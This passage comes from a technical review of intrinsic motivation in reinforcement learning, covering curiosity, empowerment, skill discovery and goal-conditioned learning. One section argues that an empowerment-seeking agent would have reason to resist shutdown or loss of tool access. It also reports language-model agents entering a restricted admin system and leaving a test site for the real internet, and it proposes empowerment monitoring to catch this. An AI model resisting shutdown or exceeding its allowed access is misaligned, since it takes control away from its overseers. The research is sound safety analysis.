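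The advantage of learning progress may be speed. In a test with handwritten digits, every 0 led to the same image again and every 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Learning progress gave almost no reward for either kind of transition after about 150 training steps. Subtracting the predicted noise took about 400 steps to reach the same level and favoured the random transitions until then.

The share of states an agent visits can overstate how well it explores when many states differ only in noise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares RND with an agent that pursues a given goal in a grid of rooms, one of which has a noisy television. RND covered 91% of the states and the goal-seeking agent 36%, but many of those states differed only in what was on the screen. RND spent two to four times as long in the television room as the goal-seeking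 agent did.

### Curiosity in language models and robots

Since 2025, researchers have added curiosity rewards to the training of large language models, which tend to settle on a few ways of reasoning. Most of these methods supplement a task reward for correct answers. *CDE* (2025) gives a bonus for responses to which the model assigns low probability. This rewards prediction error about the model's own output rather than about the world. A model can always produce improbable text by writing nonsense, so it is always exposed to the noisy-television problem. *CDE* therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward and reduces it as training goes on.

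*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) gives its bonus only to incorrect attempts, so a model earns no bonus for varying an answer that is already correct. *Count Counts* (2025) estimates how often the model has followed similar lines of reasoning and rewards the rarer ones, which improved results on reasoning benchmarks. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) comes closer to working without external reward. Its reward combines a measure of how consistent the model's lines of reasoning are with a bonus for improbable steps, and a penalty prevents a few very unlikely words from dominating the bonus.

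Other systems use curiosity to decide what information to collect. The phone-operating agent in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) looks up outside information when it is uncertain about an unfamiliar app, and keeps a summary for later. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a curiosity signal from a world model steers a robot towards experiences that improve its vision model. The paper measures success by how well the vision model reconstructs new images, so the curiosity serves a purpose its designers chose.

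### When there is nothing left to learn

In an unchanging world that the agent can learn completely, both kinds of curiosity reward shrink. Information gain goes to zero as the agent's model stops changing. Prediction error also goes to zero if outcomes are certain, and otherwise falls to the level of the noise. Rescaling can hide this decline. VIME divides its reward by a typical recent value, so the rescaled reward need not shrink. But Houthooft and colleagues note that the differences between outcomes still disappear, and a reward that is the same everywhere gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another.

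Curiosity gives the agent temporary goals. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to fetch a key before it can open a door and see the room behind it. Agents trained only on RND's reward learned to do such things, and their game scores rose. The scores did not stay high, because handling the same objects earned less and less of RND's reward as the results became familiar.

Repetition strengthens learned preferences. Each visit to a grey wall increased Pepper's preference for it, whereas each visit would make the wall less interesting to a curious agent whose model was still learning. In active inference, only the preferences affect the choice of plan once the information terms reach zero, as they did for the simulated rat when it knew the odds. If the preferences are also flat, every plan scores the same.

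Real environments are rarely so limited, and a declining reward can rise again when the agent meets something new. When Hou and colleagues trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, its learning-progress reward declined for most of the first 20 million steps, then jumped when the agent entered a part of the game it had not seen. Another learner can also supply novelty. Burda and colleagues had curiosity-driven agents control both paddles in Pong, and the rallies grew longer until they reached a limit of the game's software, which then cycled through random background colours and stopped responding to the players.

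But change in the environment sustains an agent's curiosity about its model's parameters only if the agent can learn something from that change. If the world changes purely at random, the agent has nothing more to learn once it knows the probabilities, as with a noisy television.

Curiosity about hidden states can last in such a world. In the maze where the odds changed at random, the two possibilities were equally likely at the start of every trial, so the cue always provided log 2 (0.69 nats) of information. The agent kept returning to the cue because the uncertainty it removed on one trial was back at the start of the next.

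## Empowerment and skill discovery: seeking influence over outcomes

An agent that knows exactly how its environment works can still rank states by how much it could do from each. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a measure of this. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew adds to what they could do later.

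### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin and colleagues treated the link between an agent's actions and what it later senses as a communication channel. The empowerment of a state s is the capacity of that channel:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is an action, or a sequence of n actions fixed in advance, and S′ is the state that follows. The maximum runs over every possible way of choosing actions. The mutual information splits into two parts:

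I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first part of empowerment measures the variety of outcomes, and the second measures how unpredictable they remain once the action is known. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) therefore describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner is in the hall and can drive to the kitchen or the bedroom, but a faulty motor takes it to the wrong room one time in ten. Under the best action distribution, the robot chooses each room half the time. The variety is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, the remaining uncertainty is 0.325, and the empowerment is 0.37. Empowerment would be 0.69 with a perfect motor and zero with a motor that took the robot to a random room, even though the robot would still visit both rooms equally often. Variety that the agent cannot control does not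 increase empowerment, but an agent that maximises state entropy, or the variety of its future paths, would value it.

If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. In an early demonstration, an agent in a maze could move in four directions or stay put. In an open area it could reach five squares in one step, which gives an empowerment of 1.61 nats. At the end of a corridor it could reach only two, which gives 0.69 nats.

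A television showing random patterns adds nothing to empowerment, because no action affects it. A remote control that selects one of eight channels can add at most log 8, or 2.08 nats, even if the channels are dull. Unlike a curiosity reward for learning, this value does not fade as the agent learns what the channels show. Salge and colleagues see empowerment as a complement to curiosity. It identifies good places to be once the agent knows how its surroundings respond, but they stress that it is not designed for exploration.

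The designer still has to choose what the agent senses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. If the robot's sensor covered only its battery level, a choice of rooms would add to its empowerment only if the rooms affected the battery.

### Computing the capacity

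When outcomes are noisy, the standard way to find the capacity is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action, calculate the KL divergence from its distribution of outcomes to the average distribution over all actions.
3. Multiply the action's probability by the exponential of that divergence, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
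4. Repeat from step 2 until the estimated capacity stops changing.

Actions with distinctive results gain probability at the expense of the others. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) illustrates this with an agent that has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chose all of them equally often, the mutual information would be only 0.056 nats. The algorithm's first round raises the odd action's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, and the mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats. The capacity reflects the agent's choice between two outcomes, however many redundant actions the agent has.

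Mylonas and Moreno-Bote point out that each state is a separate optimisation problem, which can be solved without results from neighbouring states. However, the computation needed for each problem grows quickly. For example, five actions over ten steps make almost ten million sequences. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the algorithm as needing too much computation for a robot to run while it is acting.

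In 2015 Mohamed and Rezende brought a cheaper approach to intrinsic motivation, based on an older bound that Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, also use. Applied to actions, it relies on a model q that guesses which action the agent took from the states before and after:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(a | s, s′)]

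The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence from the correct probabilities to the model's estimates. For the robot with the faulty motor, the bound reaches the full 0.37 nats if the model gives the action for the right room a probability of 0.9, but only 0.25 nats if it gives that action 0.7. Training the model tightens the bound, and adjusting the action distribution then raises it towards the capacity. ICM's inverse model also infers actions from their outcomes, but for a different purpose.

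### Having influence and using it

Salge and colleagues emphasise that the action distribution used to calculate the capacity only measures what the agent could do, and is not the one the agent follows. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empowerment as a property of the state, the environment and the available actions, and uses the term "on-policy empowerment" for the mutual information that the agent's actual policy produces.

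Suppose the robot with the faulty motor always drives to the kitchen. Its potential empowerment in the hall is 0.37 nats, but its realised empowerment is zero because its action never varies. An agent that maximises potential empowerment would look for a place with many exits and might then stay there, whereas one that maximises realised empowerment has to keep making different choices with predictable results. Neither formula rewards settling on a useful destination and going there.

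### Learning skills that an observer can tell apart

In skill discovery, an agent learns to use its influence in several recognisable ways. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a label, z, and follows a policy that depends on z until the episode ends. The behaviour associated with each label is called a skill. The usual objective is to maximise the mutual information between the label and the states the agent visits, I(S; Z).

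Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, estimate this with a network called a discriminator, q(z|s), which guesses the label from a single state. Their method, DIAYN, gives the agent the reward

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With ten equally likely labels, the agent receives a reward of log 10, or 2.30 nats, when the discriminator is certain of the correct label, and zero when the discriminator guesses at random. The expected reward is the bound that Mohamed and Rezende used, with labels in place of actions. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the objective can be read as the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills. The reward in SM4, the skill-based version of state marginal matching, includes the same two terms.

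DIAYN samples all skill labels with equal probability, whereas computing a true capacity would require finding the distribution over labels that maximises mutual information. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned that distribution. In tests on a simulated half-cheetah, it soon sampled only a handful of skills, because the more distinctive ones got more practice and so improved further. DIAYN kept practising every skill because it sampled them equally.

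The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along curved paths, though none of its skills moved it in a straight line. In two classic control tasks, balancing a pendulum and driving a car out of a valley, some skills solved the task although the agent never saw the task's reward.

But skills can be easy to distinguish without being very different. If an agent with two skills starts in the middle of a long corridor, and one skill stops a step to the left and the other a step to the right, a good discriminator can identify them with certainty. The agent then earns log 2, or 0.69 nats, at each step, the same as it would earn at the ends of the corridor. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised this problem and also rewarded each skill for acting as randomly as possible. Random actions would lead nearby skills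 into the same states, so the skills should move apart to remain distinguishable.

In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) observe that skill discovery methods based on mutual information tend to find simple, static behaviours, because mutual information does not depend on how far apart states are. They replace mutual information with a quantity based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. They define the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other.

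To apply this, METRA trains a network, φ, that turns each state into a point in a small space, with neighbouring states at most one unit apart. The label z is a direction in that space, and the agent earns a reward for moving that way:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Over an episode the intermediate points cancel, leaving (φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z. In the corridor, with labels of −1 and +1 and an accurate φ, stopping after one step earns a total reward of 1, while walking 20 steps earns 20.

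Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, and only METRA taught a simulated quadruped and a simulated humanoid to travel in various directions from camera images alone. The floor was coloured so that the images showed where the robot was. Exploration methods such as RND and Plan2Explore mostly produced chaotic movement. A robot has so many joints that it can keep finding new poses without going anywhere, and METRA avoids this by covering only the directions in which the robot can travel furthest.

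Because the terms cancel, a movement that ends where it began also gets zero total reward, so METRA gives no incentive to learn repetitive motions. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) encountered this problem when teaching skills based on recorded movements, and it uses DIAYN as its main method instead.

*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) shows that METRA, whose success seemed to count against mutual information, trains φ by approximately maximising a lower bound on the mutual information between labels and transitions. The policy's reward is the same bound, but it omits a term that discourages exploration. The paper also introduces contrastive successor features, a simpler method based on this analysis, which performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. The Wasserstein distance is therefore probably not essential. The analysis still supports the criticism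 of earlier methods, because omitting that term from the reward gives the policy an incentive to explore that mutual information alone does not provide.

The designer also has to choose how to measure distance. *COLLIE* (2026) compares the options: ordinary distance in space favours long journeys, a distance based on how improbable a transition is favours rarely visited states, and distance in time favours states that take long to reach. Other methods add human preferences directly. The method in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) scores states with a model trained on images and text and adjusts the skill reward by that score. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the agent learns skills while pursuing a task instead of in a separate practice phase, so the method is no longer reward-free.

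### Which policies become skills

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the skills an agent learns without a reward do not, in general, include the best policy for every reward it might later be given.

They treat each policy's state marginal as a point. The achievable points, including mixtures, form a flat-sided shape. If a reward depends only on the state, at least one of its best policies lies at a corner of this shape. Each corner is also best for some reward. An ideal set of skills would therefore include every corner.

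Mutual information selects only some of them. It equals the average KL divergence from each skill's state marginal to the average over all skills, so maximising it gives probability only to the policies that lie furthest from that average. Suppose that the robot has three basic policies and can also mix them:

| Policy | Time in kitchen, bedroom, hall | KL divergence to the skills' average | Probability as a skill |
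|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly kitchen | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Mostly bedroom | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Spread out | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |

The first two policies become skills, and their average is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The spread-out policy is too close to that average to become a skill. If a designer later rewards time in the hall, however, the spread-out policy is the best of the three, and no mixture of the two skills can match it. An agent maximising state entropy would also choose the spread-out policy.

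Every skill is therefore the best policy for some reward, but many best policies never become skills. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that there are at most as many distinct skills as states, except when extra corners lie at exactly the same distance. Adding labels beyond this limit only produces duplicates. The number of corners can be as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is 27 for three actions and three states. A controller that switches between skills during an episode can do things that no single skill does, but Eysenbach and colleagues warn that it may still fall short of the best policy.

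The skills do better as a starting point for learning a new reward. Suppose an agent starts with one state marginal and moves to another when it learns the reward. Its loss is the reward it misses compared with the best policy, plus the KL divergence from its new state marginal to the old one. An adversary chooses the reward to make this loss as large as possible. Starting from the average over the skills gives the lowest worst-case loss, which equals the maximum mutual information. In the example, this loss is 0.31 nats, compared with 0.35 for an agent that starts from the spread-out policy.

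This result relies on a KL term that assumes the agent can adjust its state marginal directly and exactly, without having to collect data or work out how a change to its policy affects which states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call this idealised. Real agents adjust the parameters of a network, and the theorem does not show that the skills' average is the best starting point for them.

### Agents that seek influence for themselves

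Preparing for any task can look much like accumulating power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Turner and others that optimal agents tend to acquire power across a wide range of objectives. An agent that maximises its own empowerment has influence as its objective. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with an agent's death and note that maximising empowerment gives the agent a natural drive to avoid it. By the same logic, such an agent would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or taking away its access to tools.

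The same quantity might help people notice when an agent gains influence. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures the realised empowerment of language-model agents that were not trained to seek it. Its method, EELMA, converts the text of observations and actions into lists of numbers, then compares how well a network can recognise later observations with and without the agent's action as input. The difference estimates how much the action affected what came later. In two text-based games small enough to calculate empowerment directly, the estimates correlated well with the true values (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

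In one experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shopping site's administration system before it could start its tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, now an old model, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. EELMA gave typing valid login details an average score of 0.27 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats) and typing invalid details −0.09. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative score reflects approximation error. Song and colleagues gave EELMA no indication that logging in mattered, and they suggest using it to watch for agents that gain access to restricted systems.

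Empowerment has also been proposed as a measure of general ability. It correlated with task performance in three of four areas of a web-browsing benchmark. The exception was online shopping, perhaps because those tasks also required reasoning about prices. An agent based on the Qwen2.5 model performed badly on Reddit tasks but still had a fairly high empowerment score, because it left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts. This makes the score a poor guide to how well the agent did its job, but someone monitoring the agent for safety might want to flag this behaviour.

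The results of a customer-service test support the measure less clearly. Small models generated invalid commands and received many different error messages. Because the messages depended on the commands, the models' empowerment was high, although they had almost no useful control.

### Agents that empower a human

An assistant could instead maximise the empowerment of the person it helps, so that it doesn't need to guess what the person wants. Salge and Polani (2017) proposed keeping a human's empowerment high as part of a replacement for Asimov's three laws of robotics. Du and others (2020) gave an assistant extra reward for the variety of final states a person could reach. Myers and others (2024) rewarded an assistant for how much the person's actions influenced the future.

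Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how maximising another agent's empowerment can go wrong. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. An assistant can either leave the goals available or block all four and activate seven switches that do nothing useful. With the switches, the person can flip one or none at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals available, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment therefore blocks every goal and activates the switches. Adding switches or time steps strengthens this preference.

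Maximising the mutual information between the person's goal and what happens does not solve the problem either. If someone rewired a lift so that each button led to the wrong floor, an observer who knew the wiring could still tell from the lift's movements which floor the person wanted. The mutual information would be as high as before, but the person would never get there. Swapping labels does no harm in DIAYN because the labels have no meaning before training, but a person's goals do, and an assistant trained with the same objective would score the same with a rewired lift as with a working one.

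Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the test environments.

They prefer a measure by Heitzig and Potham (2026), which takes the probability that a person would reach each possible goal on a list if they tried, and combines these probabilities. The useless switches add nothing to this measure, since every probability is zero when the assistant blocks the goals. They do not claim that the measure is a safe objective on its own. It depends on which goals are on the list, and a robot that maximises it can exploit that choice.

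## Goals the agent sets itself: goal-conditioned learning and outcome distributions

A skill label in DIAYN has no meaning before training, so a person who wants the robot vacuum cleaner in the bedroom must first find out which label sends it there. Goal-conditioned learning uses the desired state itself as the label. The policy, π(a|s, g), takes the current state s and a goal g and gives a probability for each action. A single network learns to reach many goals. After training, a person can give it a new goal, such as a photograph of the bedroom.

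The agent also needs goals to practise on. In much of this research, a designer chooses the distribution they are drawn from. Otherwise, the agent has to build the distribution from its own experience. If it works from camera images, it cannot pick goals at random, because almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise.

### Practising on imagined goals

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, draw the goals from a density model of past observations. Their method, RIG, works as follows:

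1. A simple exploration policy collects images, and a variational autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short code, z.
2. The agent fits a Gaussian distribution to the codes.
3. At the start of each practice episode, it draws a code, z_g, from the Gaussian and uses it as the goal.
4. At each step it receives the reward r = −‖z − z_g‖, which rises as the code of the current image approaches the goal.
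5. It stores the episode and later learns from it again with other goals substituted. A push that missed its target still shows how to get the puck to where it ended up.

Using RIG, a real robot arm learned to reach positions shown in images after about 10,000 steps, or an hour of practice. Learning to push a puck took about 25,000 steps. Over 15 test runs, the puck stopped an average of 4.5 cm from its goal, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight experience replay, an earlier method that also substitutes goals. RIG also beat earlier methods in simulation, even though Nair and colleagues let those methods practise on real images from the test distribution.

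A goal drawn this way may be impossible to reach. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that RIG assumes every state in its data is reachable at any time. If the robot vacuum cleaner has pictures of the bedroom from days when the door was open, it may set out for the bedroom when the door is shut. The 2019 method chooses goals based on the current scene. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) describes this as only a partial solution, because the model still has no explicit physical reasoning. The 2025 method builds physics into the autoencoder.

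### Skew-Fit: more practice at rare states

An agent that draws goals from its history mostly practises what it has already done, which adds more of the same to that history. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019) report in *Skew-Fit* that the original RIG experiments avoided this problem by pretraining the autoencoder on images sampled uniformly from the environment's states. When they removed this pretraining, RIG's goals covered very little. In a door-opening task, the door was closed in every goal image they show.

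Skew-Fit gives rare states more weight. It weights each stored state by q(s)^α, where q is the density model's estimate and α is negative, then fits the next density model to the weighted states. If the estimate is exact and the stored states have distribution p, the new goals are distributed in proportion to p^(1+α). Suppose the robot has ended 70% of its episodes in the kitchen, 20% in the hall and 10% in the bedroom. The table shows what happens when α is −0.5 and the robot reaches every goal it sets.

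| Round | Kitchen | Hall | Bedroom | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.09 |

Setting α to −1 makes the distribution uniform in a single round, but the method then relies heavily on the density estimate. Values closer to zero take more rounds but rely less on that estimate.

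At α = 0, the goals follow the agent's history, as Pepper's learned preferences do. But the robot would still practise going to all three rooms, choosing the kitchen in 70% of episodes and the bedroom in 10%. An agent that treated the same distribution as a preference, and maximised the expected log probability of its outcomes, would go to the kitchen every time, because the kitchen scores −0.36, the hall −1.61 and the bedroom −2.30.

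Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to a uniform distribution for any α in [−1, 0) if the density model is exact and the agent reaches its goals. If the model is inexact, a small enough correction still raises the entropy, as long as the model tends to give higher log densities to states that are more common.

On a real robot, Skew-Fit began to open a door after about three hours of practice and succeeded almost every time after five and a half. RIG without Skew-Fit began to open it only after five hours. The robot had no instruction to open the door, but images of an open door were rare in its history, so Skew-Fit made them goals more often. In a simulated task of picking up an object, Skew-Fit was the only method compared that succeeded much more often as training went on.

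Skew-Fit was also the only method to make significant progress in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. That experiment used an α of −2.5, which the proof does not cover. With an exact density model, this value would turn the starting distribution in the table into 0.04, 0.25 and 0.71, so the robot would neglect the kitchen instead of the bedroom. The maze result therefore depends on how the density model behaved in practice.

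### Varied goals, reliably reached

Pong and colleagues derive their method from the mutual information between the goal, G, and the state in which the episode ends, S:

I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G|S) = H(S) − H(S|G)

H(G|S) is an observer's remaining uncertainty about the goal after seeing the agent's final state. The objective is large when the goals are varied and the final state reveals which one the agent had. The table gives the objective's value, in nats, for five versions of the robot.

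| Goals | Behaviour | H(G) | H(G\|S) | I(S; G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | Always reaches it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three rooms equally | Ignores the goal and picks a room at random | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Three rooms equally | Reaches the goal 80% of the time, otherwise ends in either other room | 1.10 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | Always reaches the goal | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Three rooms equally | Always reaches the goal | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

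A robot that ignores its goals can have the highest possible state entropy, but a person could not direct it anywhere. Pong and colleagues therefore want an agent that can reach the goals it is given as well as visit every state. Skew-Fit raises H(G), the entropy of the goals. Ordinary goal-conditioned learning lowers H(G|S), the uncertainty about the goal given the state reached, which is zero for an agent that always reaches its goal.

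The robot could also score 1.10 without reaching any of its goals if, like the rewired lift, it always went to the wrong room but a different one for each goal. The reward in RIG and Skew-Fit rules this out because it is low when the robot goes to the wrong room, however consistently it does so. This reward relies on the same bound as DIAYN's, with goals in place of labels, but the agent does not learn the discriminator from scratch. The reward is the negative distance between the codes of the goal and the final state, which corresponds to a discriminator that is most confident when the two are the same.

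Skew-Fit chooses goals without checking whether the policy can reach them. A television showing random pictures would fill the robot's history with rare images, and Skew-Fit would probably keep proposing those images as goals. They would raise H(G), but they would also raise H(G|S), because the robot could not make a chosen picture appear.

Lee and colleagues show that goal-conditioned learning is a special case of state marginal matching if the agent learns the distribution of goals together with the policy. They start from SM4, their version with several skills, and let each skill be the task of reaching one particular state. Suppose the agent gets there and stays forever. The skill's state marginal, ρ_z, is then 1 at the goal, and so is the probability p(z|s) that a visitor to that state is using that skill. The logarithms of both are zero, so they drop out of SM4's reward. With p* for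 the target and p(g) for the probability of drawing goal g, the average of what remains is

E[log p*(g) − log p(g)] = −KL( p(g) || p* )

This is highest when the agent draws its goals from the target distribution. If a designer wants the robot to spend 40% of its time in the kitchen, 10% in the hall and 50% in the bedroom, the robot can draw its goals in those proportions.

The match is exact only when episodes are long enough that travel time doesn't matter. Suppose episodes last ten steps, and the robot starts each one in the kitchen and has to cross the hall to reach the bedroom. It would spend 46% of its time in the kitchen, 14% in the hall and 40% in the bedroom. Skew-Fit's analysis avoids this problem by counting only the final state of each episode.

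Lee and colleagues recommend goal-conditioned learning when goals are easy to sample or when a person will supply one later. They suggest that an agent may explore better by learning skills with abstract labels if nobody will specify a goal state.

### Starting from a desired outcome

In *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021) derive the reward from the goal instead of choosing a distance measure. They treat reaching the goal g as if it were an observation and ask which actions would best explain it.

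Suppose first that the agent must reach g immediately after step t. A model of the environment, together with a default distribution over actions, gives a probability for every trajectory. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on g multiplies each trajectory's probability by p(g|s_t, a_t), the chance that its last state and action lead to the goal. The agent looks for the policy whose trajectories have the smallest KL divergence to this conditioned distribution. The environment's own transition probabilities appear on both sides and cancel, so the agent has to maximise

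E[log p(g|s_t, a_t)] − Σ KL( π(·|s) || p(·|s) )

where the sum covers the earlier steps and p(·|s) is the default distribution over actions. The first term is the reward and the second keeps the policy close to the default. If the robot with the faulty motor is in the hall and its goal is the bedroom, driving towards the bedroom earns log 0.9, or −0.11. Driving towards the kitchen earns log 0.1, or −2.30.

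Usually nobody knows when the agent will reach its goal, so Rudner and colleagues treat the arrival time as another unknown. At each step, the agent weights the reward by its estimate of the probability of arriving next, and gives the remaining weight to later steps. This learned weighting replaces the fixed discount factor that ordinary reinforcement learning uses to reduce the value of later rewards. It can effectively end an episode early when the agent gets into a position from which it cannot recover.

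The resulting algorithm, ODAC, generally learned faster than the alternatives on six simulated movement and manipulation tasks, each with one distant goal that stayed the same in every episode. The alternatives included an agent with a hand-designed reward, which was slightly ahead only on the simplest task. In a task with a robot arm and a block, ODAC reduced the distance to the goal to 19% of its starting value, compared with 53% when the discount factor was fixed.

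The learned model of the environment seems to have mattered less. Rudner and colleagues also tried replacing it with a crude substitute, a fixed Laplace distribution over the next state centered on the current one. The log probability of the goal is then a negative distance between the current state and the goal, up to scaling and a constant. This version did about as well as the original on most tasks, so much of ODAC's success may come from combining a distance-like reward with the learned discount.

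Conditioning on an outcome is similar to giving an active inference agent a prior preference with nearly all its probability on one state. Both let a designer specify the goal without writing a separate reward for every step, but the two objectives differ in how they account for risk. Suppose one plan takes the robot to a place from which its last move succeeds half the time. Another plan takes it, with equal probability, to a place where the last move succeeds 90% of the time or to one where it succeeds 10% of the time. Both plans have a 50% chance of success, so they have the same expected log preference if all failures are equally preferred. Rudner and colleagues' reward averages the logarithms of the chances of success from each place, which gives −0.69 for the first plan and −1.20 for the second, so their agent would choose the first.

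Their objective also has no term for information gain, which an active inference agent keeps however sharp its preference is.

### Contrastive learning and a single distant goal

Most recent work on reaching goals without a reward builds on *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agent learns one representation, φ(s, a), for the current state and action and another, ψ(s_f), for a future state. It trains them to pick out the state that really came later in an episode from states taken from other episodes. After training, their inner product estimates

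φ(s, a)·ψ(s_f) = log p(s_f|s, a) − log p(s_f)

The value of an action is the log of how many times more likely a future state, s_f, becomes after the action. Suppose a quarter of all future states in a robot's data are in the bedroom, but the share rises to three-quarters after the robot drives there from the hall. The value of that action is then log 3, or about 1.10. To reach a goal, the agent sets s_f to that goal and chooses actions with high values. A designer doesn't need to supply a reward or a measure of distance, because the agent learns from its own trajectories which states follow which.

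In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) also removed the practice goals. Their agent collected all its data while attempting one difficult goal, although it still learned from that data with many substituted goals. The tasks were so hard that a random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each robot task or 400,000 episodes of a spiral maze. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block to another bin, 15,895 at inserting a peg and 11,724 at the maze. In the block task, it learned to move its hand, then push the block, then pick it up, all before its first success. It also did better than an agent that practised on goals people had chosen to range from easy to hard.

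Liu and colleagues could not explain why this worked. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* attributes the exploration to an implicit reward, ψ(s)·ψ(g), which is high when a state's representation is similar to the goal's. At first, all states have similar representations, so the reward is high everywhere. Training pushes the representations of visited states apart and, if the agent has not found the goal there, makes them less similar to the goal's. Unvisited states then have a higher reward by comparison, so the agent explores them. Once the agent reaches the goal, the representations of states along its route become similar to the goal's, and it follows that route again.

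The agent still explored one room after another when the researchers gave it a random vector instead of a real goal. In another test, they gave a patch of floor the same representation as the goal, and the agent often made a detour to it, even in episodes where it also reached the real goal. The agent pursued whatever its network represented as similar to the goal.

Deeper networks have made contrastive agents much more capable. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained networks with up to 1,024 layers, where four had been typical. With up to 64 layers instead of four, agents spent two to five times as much time near their goals in robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times as much in long mazes and more than 50 times as much in tasks with a simulated humanoid. Performance often improved in jumps. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw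 itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked. A 256-layer network learned to vault over a wall that blocked the way in a maze.

To find out why depth helped, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on data that a third network had collected. The deep network learned much more than the shallow one when the collector was deep. When the collector was shallow, both did badly because the data covered too little of the environment. Depth therefore improved both the agent's exploration and what it could learn from the data it collected. Wang and colleagues found little evidence that extra layers helped when the agent learned only from a fixed dataset.

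Wang and colleagues' agents drew their goals from a distribution supplied with each task. Two contrastive learning papers from 2026 also leave the choice of goals to a designer. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* trains without external rewards but samples goals from a given distribution. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* uses a single fixed goal and compares "goal engineering" with designing a detailed reward.

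## Where the objectives are mathematically the same

Several of the agents described so far maximise the same expression under different names, but usually only under certain conditions on how predictable the world is, what the agent already knows, and whether it follows a fixed plan. Most of the algebra compares the distribution of outcomes the agent predicts, Q(o), with its target distribution, which in active inference is the prior preference, P(o).

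### Seeking the peak or matching the whole target

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, distinguish two ways to pursue a target. An evidence objective maximises the expected log probability of outcomes under the target. A divergence objective minimises the KL divergence from the predicted outcomes to the target. Expanding the KL divergence shows how they are related:

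E[log P(o)] = −KL( Q(o) || P(o) ) − H(Q(o))

An agent that maximises the left-hand side therefore moves towards the target and narrows its range of outcomes. Suppose the target for the robot vacuum cleaner is 40% kitchen, 10% hall and 50% bedroom. If it always goes to the bedroom, its expected log probability is −0.69, compared with −0.94 if it visits the rooms in the target proportions, so always going to the bedroom does better on the evidence objective. Matching the target proportions does better on the divergence objective, because the divergence is then zero, compared with 0.69 for always going to the bedroom.

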